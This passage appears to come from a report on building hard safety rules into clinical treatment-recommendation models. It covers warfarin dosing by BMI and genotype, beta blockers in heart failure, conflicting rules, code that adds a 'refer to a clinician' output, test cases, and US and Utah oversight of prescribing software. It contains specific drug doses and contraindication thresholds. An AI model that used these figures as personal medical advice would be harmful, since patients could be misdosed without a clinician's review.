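Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. They also offer another possible explanation for the overrides, that prescribers override nearly everything out of habit. The override rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. An earlier dose shows only that the patient received the drug, so clinicians should check a sample of charts for reactions before narrowing such a rule.

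### The body mass index rule

Sun and Tsiourvas based their warfarin rule, which bars the low dose (21 mg a week or less) above a BMI of 30, on a formula that other researchers had fitted to 831 patients with stable doses:

average weekly dose in mg = 12.34 + 0.69 × BMI

The formula gives an average dose of 33 mg at a BMI of 30 and 26 mg at a BMI of 20, and both are medium doses. The average falls to 21 mg only at a BMI of 12.6, so the formula doesn't justify a cutoff at 30. A rule based on the average would bar the low dose for practically everyone.

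A bigger problem is how widely patients vary around the average. According to *Personalized approach of medication by indirect anticoagulants tailored to the patient*, BMI explained between 1% and 5.7% of the variation in warfarin dose in three groups of patients. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms*, which uses the same international dataset as Sun and Tsiourvas, gives a standard deviation of 17.42 mg for the weekly dose. Even if BMI explained 5.7% of the variation, knowing it would reduce the standard deviation only to:

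17.42 × √(1 − 0.057) ≈ 16.9 mg

If doses followed a normal distribution with this spread around 33 mg, about 24% of patients with a BMI of 30 would need 21 mg or less.

Figures from real patients are close to this rough estimate. Alshammari, Altuwayjiri and colleagues (2020), in *Warfarin Dosing Requirement According to Body Mass Index*, studied 301 patients on stable doses at a hospital in Riyadh, 176 of them obese. The obese patients needed more warfarin on average, 32.2 mg a week compared with 27.4 mg for patients of normal weight. But the lower quartile of their doses was 21.0 mg, so about a quarter of them were stable on a dose that the rule bars. The share may differ in Sun and Tsiourvas's data. They don't report it, but anyone with the dataset could calculate it.

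Genes affect the dose much more than BMI does. In *The Genetic Polymorphisms of CYP2C9 and VKORC1 in the Saudi Population*, patients with the G/G form of the VKORC1 gene needed 6.23 mg a day (about 44 mg a week) more than patients with the A/A form, after adjustment for age and sex. By the formula above, BMI would have to rise by 63 points to raise the dose as much.

The split in Sun and Tsiourvas's decision tree shows what happens when the gene and the rule point to different doses. As described earlier, the patient gets a medium dose if:

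*M* × (BMI > 30) − 0.76 × (VKORC1 A/A) ≥ −0.16

Setting *M* to 0 turns the rule off and leaves the rest of the split unchanged:

| Patient | Dose with the rule | Dose if *M* were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| BMI 30 or less, not A/A | Medium | Medium |
| BMI 30 or less, A/A | Low | Low |
| BMI above 30, not A/A | Medium | Medium |
| BMI above 30, A/A | Medium | Low |

The rule changes the dose only for heavy patients with the A/A form, whose genes suggest a low dose. Some of them will still need a medium dose, but for the others the rule causes an overdose, which raises the risk of bleeding. About 27% of patients in the international dataset have the A/A form, although the share among heavy patients may differ.

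An average over all obese patients would hide this harm. In the Riyadh data, a medium dose was right for between half and three quarters of these patients, and a low dose for about a quarter. The medium dose is therefore the better choice for the group as a whole, and the rule appears to work.

Clinicians could narrow the condition to "BMI above 30 and not A/A", but in this tree the narrower rule would never change a recommendation. It seems better to drop the rule and let the network use body size as one of its features. Weight may be a more useful measure than BMI. In *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation*, a model with age, creatinine and weight explained 16% of the variation in dose, compared with 11% when BMI replaced weight. If clinicians still worry that heavy patients will get too low a dose, a warning would let them take the gene into account.

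### A contraindication that trials reversed

Beta blockers slow the heart and make it contract less forcefully. In heart failure, the heart already pumps too little blood, and beta blockers were contraindicated for the condition until the late 1990s, according to *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*. Doctors had good reason to be careful, because the drugs temporarily weaken the heart when treatment begins and can make the patient suddenly worse, as *The Use of β-Blockers in Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction* explains.

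Large randomised trials then showed that the drugs save lives over a longer period. The table gives the results of two of these trials, taken from *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*.

| Trial and drug | Patients | Follow-up | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBIS-II, bisoprolol | 2,647 | 1.3 years on average | 11.8% | 17.3% | 0.66 (0.54 to 0.81) |
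| MERIT-HF, metoprolol | 3,991 | 1 year | 7.2% | 11.0% | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.81) |

A third trial, COPERNICUS, found a similar reduction with carvedilol in patients with severe heart failure. CIBIS-II was stopped early because the benefit was so clear.

A model with the old contraindication as a hard constraint would never have recommended a beta blocker for these patients. For 1,000 patients like those in CIBIS-II, that would mean about 55 more deaths over 1.3 years.

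Hospital records probably couldn't have settled the question. Few patients with heart failure would have received beta-blockers, and doctors may have chosen those who seemed strong enough to tolerate them. Even the MDC trial, a small randomised trial of metoprolol in 383 patients, left room for doubt. It found 34% fewer primary outcome events, but the confidence interval ran from a 62% reduction to a 6% increase. Records can give clinicians a reason to question such a rule, but withdrawing this one took trials with thousands of patients.

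The evidence also didn't justify deleting the rule. All three large trials enrolled stable patients, and *Hypertension Management in the High Cardiovascular Risk Population* still excludes patients with acutely worsening heart failure from standard beta blocker treatment. One beta blocker, bucindolol, didn't significantly reduce deaths. The dose matters too, since patients in CIBIS-II started on 1.25 mg a day and increased to at most 10 mg. A revised rule could bar beta blockers during an acute episode and, for stable patients, bar a full starting dose but allow a low one, provided the model lists the two doses as separate options. The FDA's 2016 revision of the metformin label likewise replaced a broad restriction with a narrower one.

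A developer can look for outdated rules by plotting how many records break each rule each month. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Staff found no error in the alert's code. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time, and the alert no longer matched how people worked. A similar jump in records that break a prescribing rule would be a reason to check for new trials, labels or guidelines.

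### Patients who did well on a barred drug

Good outcomes after a barred treatment don't prove that the treatment is safe. Suppose a rule covers 800 frail patients and 200 robust ones. Doctors mostly follow the rule, but they make exceptions more readily for robust patients. The invented figures below show how many patients had a complication.

| | Frail | Robust | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred drug | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
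| Allowed drug | 234 of 780 (30%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 242 of 940 (26%) |

The barred drug is worse for both frail and robust patients, but it looks safer overall because two thirds of the patients who took it were robust. A developer who saw only the overall results might ask the clinicians to drop a good rule.

If the records include frailty, the developer can compare frail patients who received the barred drug with frail patients who didn't. Even then, if 8 of 20 patients had complications, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If the records don't include frailty, the developer can compare hospital admissions in the year before treatment. If the patients who received the barred drug had fewer admissions, they were probably healthier from the start, since the drug can't have caused that difference.

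The records can also make a barred drug look more dangerous than it is. If doctors use it only as a last resort, the patients who receive it will be unusually ill, and their poor outcomes could make an outdated rule appear correct.

### Protecting the rule or learning from the records

The case for keeping a rule in force is that a model can repeat the errors in its records, which can be very one-sided, as the kidney alerts show. Masud and colleagues cite a six-fold increase in the risk of drug-related injuries after inappropriate overrides.

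Beta blockers are the best argument against fixed rules. A fixed rule doesn't change when evidence goes against it, and it may also keep that evidence from accumulating. Suppose a rule applies to 800 patients a year and doctors break it for 3% of them, which produces 24 records of the barred treatment. If doctors begin to follow the model and break the rule for only 0.5%, there will be four records a year, and the hospital will learn almost nothing about the treatment.

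The hospital can keep the rule in the model and still review it regularly. Whenever the rule changes a recommendation, the system should store the original recommendation, the replacement and, if the clinician departs from the replacement, the reason. The clinicians responsible for the rule should review these cases on a fixed date, or sooner if a drug label changes or a large trial is published. They should decide in advance what would persuade them to change the rule.

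The evidence needed to withdraw a rule depends on its type. For a rule of thumb such as the BMI rule, a few hundred patients with known correct doses may be enough. If the records favour a treatment that is contraindicated because of serious harm, reviewers should look for trials, and the model should follow the rule in the meantime. Waiting can deny patients a useful treatment, as the beta blocker trials show, so the review shouldn't take years.

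### Rules that together bar every treatment

Rules can also disagree with each other. Suppose a model chooses among drugs A, B and C, and three rules fire for the same patient:

- The kidney rule bars A and B.
- The interaction rule bars A and B.
- The allergy rule bars C, because the patient has a severe allergy to it.

No drug is left, but P-ReLU still picks the lowest score. Each rule adds *M* separately, so with *M* = 1,000 the scores are:

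| Drug | Predicted risk | Rules that bar it | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 2,000.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 2 | 2,000.35 |
| C | 0.70 | 1 | 1,000.70 |

The network recommends C, even though the patient is severely allergic to it and it has the highest predicted risk. It chooses C only because fewer rules bar it than bar the other drugs. The output doesn't show the clinician that C is also barred.

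The number of rules partly reflects how the developer wrote them, so it doesn't measure danger. The label's advice on metformin and X-ray dye, for example, became five rules. A patient with both liver disease and heart failure who is due for a scan would trigger two of them, and the network would add *M* twice for a single instruction.

Other ways of barring a treatment fail differently:

| Method | Scores for A, B and C | Result |
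|---|---|---|
| Add *M* at most once per drug | 1,000.20, 1,000.35 and 1,000.70 | Recommends A, as if there were no rules |
| Replace the predicted risk with infinity | ∞, ∞ and ∞ | A tie, which the software may settle by taking the first drug on the list |
| Replace the raw score with minus infinity before a softmax | exp(−∞) = 0 for each, so each probability is 0 / 0 | Undefined |

An undefined result is the easiest of these to notice, but only if the software checks for it. Some functions that find the highest value return a position in the list even when the values are undefined, and a program could turn that position into a drug name.

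The remedy is an explicit "refer to a clinician" output. In PyTorch, the developer can add it at the point where the model chooses:

```python
def recommend(scores, blocked):        # blocked: True where any rule bars a drug
    choice = scores.masked_fill(blocked, torch.inf).argmin(dim=1)
    choice[blocked.all(dim=1)] = -1    # -1 means "refer to a clinician"
    return choice
```

The developer can also build this output into P-ReLU as an extra option with a fixed score that no rule may change. The score has to be higher than any possible prediction and lower than the score of any barred drug. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1 and *M* is 1,000, a score of 500 works. Allowed drugs score below 500 and barred drugs score at least 1,000, so the network refers the patient exactly when no drug is allowed. In the example, the network makes a referral because 500 is lower than 1,000.70.

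"Refer to a clinician" leaves the treatment decision open, whereas "no drug" is a treatment decision with its own risks, and a rule might bar it for a patient with a dangerous blood clot. The clinician should see which rules fired and what each one barred, because one of them may rest on a wrong entry. Among the overridden allergy alerts that Masud and colleagues studied, 16.3% of the recorded reactions were nausea, which is often a side effect rather than an allergy. If that were true of this patient, correcting the record would make drug C available again.

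Developers can find many of these conflicts before anyone uses the model. They list every combination of rules that together bar all the treatments, then check whether one patient could meet the conditions of every rule in the combination. A standard linear programming solver can do this check for conditions in the *Ax* > *b* form. In the example, the allergy rule and the kidney rule together bar every treatment, as do the allergy rule and the interaction rule. Clinicians can then decide in advance what should happen to such patients, perhaps by adding another drug to the list.

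## Testing the model and putting it to use

Before using the model, a hospital has to check that the rule works in its own software, decide whether the rule should also restrict clinicians, and make someone responsible for keeping the rule up to date.

### What the guarantee covers

As proved earlier, P-ReLU can't recommend a barred treatment when the rule fires. But the rule uses the patient's recorded data, which may be incomplete or wrong. Suppose 100 patients have a contraindication to a drug, and it is recorded for 85 of them. The rule can protect at most 85 patients, however large *M* is. If the diagnosis appears only in a doctor's free-text note for five of those 85, and the rule doesn't use such notes, the maximum falls to 80.

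For the other 20, the model works as if there were no contraindication. If it recommends the drug to 30% of similar patients without the contraindication, it will also recommend it to about six of these 20.

A hospital can estimate its own figure by having clinicians read charts to find patients with the contraindication, then checking how many of those patients have it in the coded data. If 17 of 20 do, the estimate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%, so the hospital needs a larger sample.

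A recorded value can also be wrong. Muscles produce creatinine, so a patient who has lost muscle during a long illness may have a low creatinine level despite poor kidney function. The record might show an eGFR of 34 when the patient's kidneys really filter at 26 mL/min/1.73 m². A rule that blocks metformin below 30 would not apply, and the model might recommend the drug even though the software is working as designed. This patient would be protected only if the clinicians had also made the label's advice against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45 a hard constraint, or if someone ordered a test that depends less on muscle, such as cystatin C.

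Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, measured missing information and rule-breaking separately. Their system sorts cancers of the womb lining into four risk groups. Some findings decide the group by themselves. For example, a tumour with a certain mutation in the POLE gene is low risk even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. In an audit of 212 patients with a decisive finding, the system detected the finding in 201 and followed the rule for all of them. It missed the finding in the other 11 and put five of them in the wrong group, an overall failure rate of 2.4%.

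The same thing happened on a second dataset of 95 patients. The system made 15 errors, all of them among the 20 patients whose tumour type it had identified differently from the reference. In 14 of the 15, it put a high-risk patient in a lower-risk group. The rule for high-risk tumours couldn't prevent these errors because the system hadn't identified the tumour type that triggers it.

### Tests before use

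A developer can test the rule's code with a handful of invented patients. These cases check the `kidney_rule` function from the section on writing rules:

```python
cases = [                        # eGFR, age of result in days, expected answer
    (29.9, 10, "fires"),
    (30.0, 10, "does not fire"),
    (52.0, 365, "does not fire"),
    (52.0, 366, "unknown"),
    (22.0, 366, "fires"),        # an old low value keeps the rule active
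    (None, None, "unknown"),
]
for egfr, age, expected in cases:
    assert kidney_rule(egfr, age) == expected
```

Other failures appear only when the rule runs with real data, the drug list and the other rules:

| Test | Example | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Values on either side of a threshold | eGFR of 29.9, 30 and 30.1 | "Below" coded as "at or below", or a value rounded before the test |
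| Change of unit | 54 mL/min entered as 0.9 mL/s | The rule fires for nearly everyone |
| Missing value | No eGFR in the record | The software fills in an average and the rule doesn't fire |
| Stale value | A normal result from 13 months ago | The model relies on an outdated result |
| New drug code | A new tablet that combines metformin with another drug | The barred set leaves out the new product |
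| Overlapping rules | Two rules that together bar every drug | The model recommends a barred drug instead of referring the patient |
| Exception to a rule | One patient who meets the exception and one who just misses it | The exception applies to the wrong patients |
| Different user or time | Another clinic opens the record | The rule runs at the wrong point in the patient's care |
| Comparison with the rule text | A second program, written from the text alone | The deployed rule differs from the one that clinicians approved |

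Tumours with an abnormal p53 gene are high risk, except for very early ones that haven't grown into the muscle of the womb. EndoGov's code applied this exception wrongly to two patients, whom the 212-patient audit had left out as borderline cases. When Dai and colleagues replaced the system's language model with two others in turn, the same two errors appeared each time because the mistake was in the fixed rules.

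A Mayo Clinic alert reminded staff to check a patient's home medications during a hospital admission. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that it also appeared at the wrong time, when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record.

To check the coded rule against its text, someone who hasn't seen the original code should write a second version from the text. The developer then runs both versions on past patients and compares when the rule applies. Checking only that the model never recommends a barred drug would miss some errors, such as a rule that wrongly bars metformin for everyone.

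The tests should also cover the whole path from the patient's record to the clinician's screen. A useful test patient is one for whom the model recommends metformin when the rule is switched off. If the model already recommends insulin for a patient without the rule, the test will pass even if the rule doesn't work.

Dai and colleagues tested EndoGov's final check with 26 difficult cases. Eight paired a rule with a contradictory decision, five had missing fields, eight had abnormal combinations of inputs and five were at the boundary between cancer stages. The check caught all 26. Because they chose the cases, the result shows that the check handles the problems they thought of, but it doesn't give a failure rate for real patients.

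### When clinicians can't easily override a rule

Some hospitals block clinicians' orders as well. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises a randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals of a near-absolute block on ordering warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. The second drug is an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin.

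The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. If a clinician in the intervention group tried to prescribe both drugs, the computer blocked the order. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians to warn them, as the hospital already did.

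The researchers counted the block as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group. In the control group, where the computer recorded 148 such orders without showing an alert, it happened after 13.5%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

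The block also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment against infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board had originally questioned whether denying the control group the block was ethical. After six months, the board stopped the trial because of the delays, although Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four patients was harmed.

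Only 52 patients in the intervention group had orders that triggered the block, so four delays is a rate of about 8%. The researchers didn't measure how much bleeding the block prevented, so the trial can't show whether it did more good than harm. The trial also tested only one pair of drugs. Still, it shows that a medically sound rule with two ways around it can delay necessary treatment.

A later systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites these delays as a reason to watch for unintended effects. The randomised trials it reviewed tested only alerts that interrupt the clinician. Every study of passive alerts reported positive results, but none was randomised. Many studies described their alerts in too little detail for the reviewers to tell which design features mattered.

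Some newer systems in China reserve the full block for the most serious problems. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* describes a county hospital where the software blocks contraindicated prescriptions and the physician can't appeal. For a drug that is "not recommended", the physician can give a reason, and a pharmacist reviews it. For a caution, the physician only sees a reminder.

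*Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* describes a primary care system that divides its rules differently. It fully blocks clear errors, such as a dose above the maximum, but for some drugs that need a clinical assessment in severe kidney or liver disease, the physician can continue after confirming the order. The same kidney rule could therefore block a prescription outright in one system and only require confirmation in the other.

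A hard constraint in a recommendation model is less restrictive than any of these blocks, because it applies only to the model's suggestions:

| Situation | Block on the model's suggestion | Block on the clinician's order |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is right, but the clinician wants the barred drug | The clinician can still order it | The order stops |
| The rule is wrong for this patient | The clinician has to think of the drug without the model's help | Treatment waits until someone overrides the block |

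A hospital can therefore accept a hard constraint on the model without accepting one on its staff.

Blocking a drug can still cause delays if clinicians depend on the model's suggestions. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) warn about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This bias includes failing to act because the software didn't prompt the user. To reduce this risk, the screen should list the barred drug with the rule that excluded it and the value that triggered the rule.

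### Dividing authority between rules and a language model

EndoGov first collects findings from tissue images, molecular tests and the clinical record. It then compares them with 12 rules from clinical guidelines. If a decisive rule applies, it sets the risk group, and the language model can't change it. A decisive rule applied to 279 of 541 patients. For the others, the system uses a table from the guidelines, and the language model only when the result is uncertain. Finally, it checks the answer against the rules that apply.

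When several rules apply, EndoGov follows the one with the highest priority. If two rules with the same priority conflict, it assigns the higher-risk group. Prescribing rules that only bar drugs don't need priorities unless one rule is an exception to another.

Dai and colleagues compared several combinations of rules and models on the same findings. The last column covers the 224 patients to whom a decisive rule applied.

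| System | Correct risk group | Broke a decisive rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, then a rule filter | 52.9% | 0% |
| Rules and logistic regression, no language model | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.9% |

The rule filter stopped GPT-4o from breaking decisive rules but barely improved its other answers. Changing the language model inside EndoGov greatly affected accuracy but did not change how often the system broke a rule. The 0.9% refers to the two patients affected by the faulty exception.

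The version without a language model broke no decisive rules and was more accurate than EndoGov with Qwen. A hospital should try a simple model like this before adding a language model, especially if the rules already settle most cases. EndoGov assigns risk groups rather than prescribing drugs. The reference answers for the second dataset came from the same guidelines as its rules, so matching them shows that EndoGov applies the guidelines correctly but doesn't show that it improves treatment.

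Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, describe a system that writes herbal prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. A language model compares possible diagnoses with the patient's signs and symptoms, then drafts a prescription. Fixed checks examine the draft before the patient sees it:

- 22 pairs of herbs that tradition forbids combining
- maximum doses for 15 toxic herbs
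- 14 herbs that are banned in pregnancy
- a request for human review if the patient is under 14 or over 70
- a refusal to prescribe Western medicines or recommend surgery

If a draft breaks a rule, the system rejects it and the language model writes a new one. The system never just deletes the forbidden herb, which makes sense for a mixture because the remaining herbs may not work as a treatment without it. But the model could repeat the mistake, so a system like this needs a limit on the number of attempts, after which a person takes over.

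Liu and colleagues tested the diagnostic part on 200 cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method raised the score by about 0.27 for a model that often failed to finish its answers, but lowered it by about 0.1 for two models that were more reliable. The tests ended before the prescription stage, so they didn't cover the safety checks.

The evidence for the checks comes from 21 software tests, which also cover other parts of the system. In these tests, the software blocked a forbidden pair of herbs, flagged 50 g of ephedra as an overdose and blocked safflower for a pregnant patient. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the language model's drafts break a rule or how many attempts it needs to correct them. No expert in traditional Chinese medicine has reviewed the system's output yet.

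### US guidance and Utah's prescribing programme

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals the agency regulates as a medical device. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines.
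- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that uses recorded diagnoses and laboratory values can meet the first two conditions. The third is a problem for P-ReLU because it recommends a single treatment. Faruq and Deoras explain that a list of options meets this condition, even if the software ranks them, but a specific treatment instruction doesn't. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements. One of their examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

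A prescribing rule that leaves only one drug on the model's list doesn't make that drug the only appropriate choice, because the list may be missing other good options. Showing all the allowed treatments, ranked by the outcomes P-ReLU already predicts, would be safer.

For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown, such as a missing eGFR. Urgent decisions are a problem because the clinician has less time to review the recommendation. The FDA treats sepsis alarm software as a device, so Delphi, which recommends drug doses for sepsis, would probably be one too.

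The exemption doesn't cover software that prescribes directly to patients. Utah allows one such system, an AI program from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically permit this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A 2024 law lets the state grant temporary waivers, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Companies must submit a safety plan, and state officials monitor the pilot and report to the legislature.

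The programme has strict limits. Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the AI can't issue new prescriptions or change a patient's treatment. It can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, provided a human clinician first prescribed them. Medical Economics (2026) lists the exclusions:

- controlled substances
- pain medication
- drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder
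- injectable drugs
- drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring

The last exclusion avoids many of the problems with old or missing test results. It should also rule out warfarin, because patients on it need regular blood tests.

For the drugs that remain, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the company checks the patient's prescription history and uses a commercial drug database to screen for allergies, interactions and contraindications. If a check finds a problem, the patient goes to a physician. Blocking the AI in this programme also blocks the order, so the referral must be quick or the patient may run out of medication.

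In Utah, physicians review the AI's first renewal decisions before it works alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that they review the first 250 patients, while Hooper Lundy, a law firm, says they review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Even if the physicians found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. The review is also a weak test of rare contraindications, because if one patient in 100 has a particular contraindication, 250 patients will include only two or three with it. Invented test patients can provide more of these cases.

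Utah's medical board wants the state to stop the pilot, Constantin reported in July in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). The 12-month agreement began in late 2025, according to Drug Topics (2026), so it would expire around the end of 2026 unless the state extended it.

### Who owns a rule

Every rule should have a named clinician responsible for its medical content. For the metformin rule, this could be a kidney or diabetes specialist. A pharmacist should maintain the list of products, and the developer should maintain the code. A committee that includes all three should approve changes, so that a developer can't alter a threshold alone and a clinician can't change a rule without someone testing it.

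The hospital should keep a record for each rule. For metformin, it might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Don't recommend metformin if the eGFR is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m² |
| Source | The drug label, with its revision date and the relevant passage |
| Owner | A named specialist and a deputy |
| Data | The equation for eGFR, the unit and the maximum age of a result |
| Barred set | Every product whose active ingredient is metformin |
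| Version | The rule's version number, the date it took effect and who approved it |
| Next review | A fixed date, or earlier if the label changes |
| Tests | The test cases and the result of the latest run |

The system should store the rule's version number with each recommendation. If a patient later comes to harm, the hospital can find out which threshold was in force that day. A missed review date should trigger a reminder to the rule's owner but leave the rule active, because the contraindicated drug is still dangerous after that date.

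EndoGov links each rule to the guideline passage it came from. One researcher turned the guideline tables into rules, a second checked them independently, and they settled any differences by rereading the guideline. Dai and colleagues also plan to have three cancer specialists review the rules. Dai's team estimates that a full update after a guideline change would take three to five person-days, including tests and clinical approval. The estimate covers only 12 rules on one disease, so a hospital with hundreds of prescribing rules would need permanent staff to keep them up to date.

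New rules need closer attention at first. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) suggests reviewing hospital alerts after one, three and six months. The reviews should cover how often an alert appears, how often clinicians accept it, whether it has the intended effect and whether it causes new problems. Later reviews matter because early success may not last, as the Pennsylvania trial showed.

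The owner also needs a way to suspend a harmful rule quickly. In P-ReLU, the developer can do this by setting every entry in the rule's `barred` list to 0, and can change a threshold by editing *b*. Neither change requires retraining, but each creates a new version of the model, which the developer should put through all the tests again before clinicians use it.
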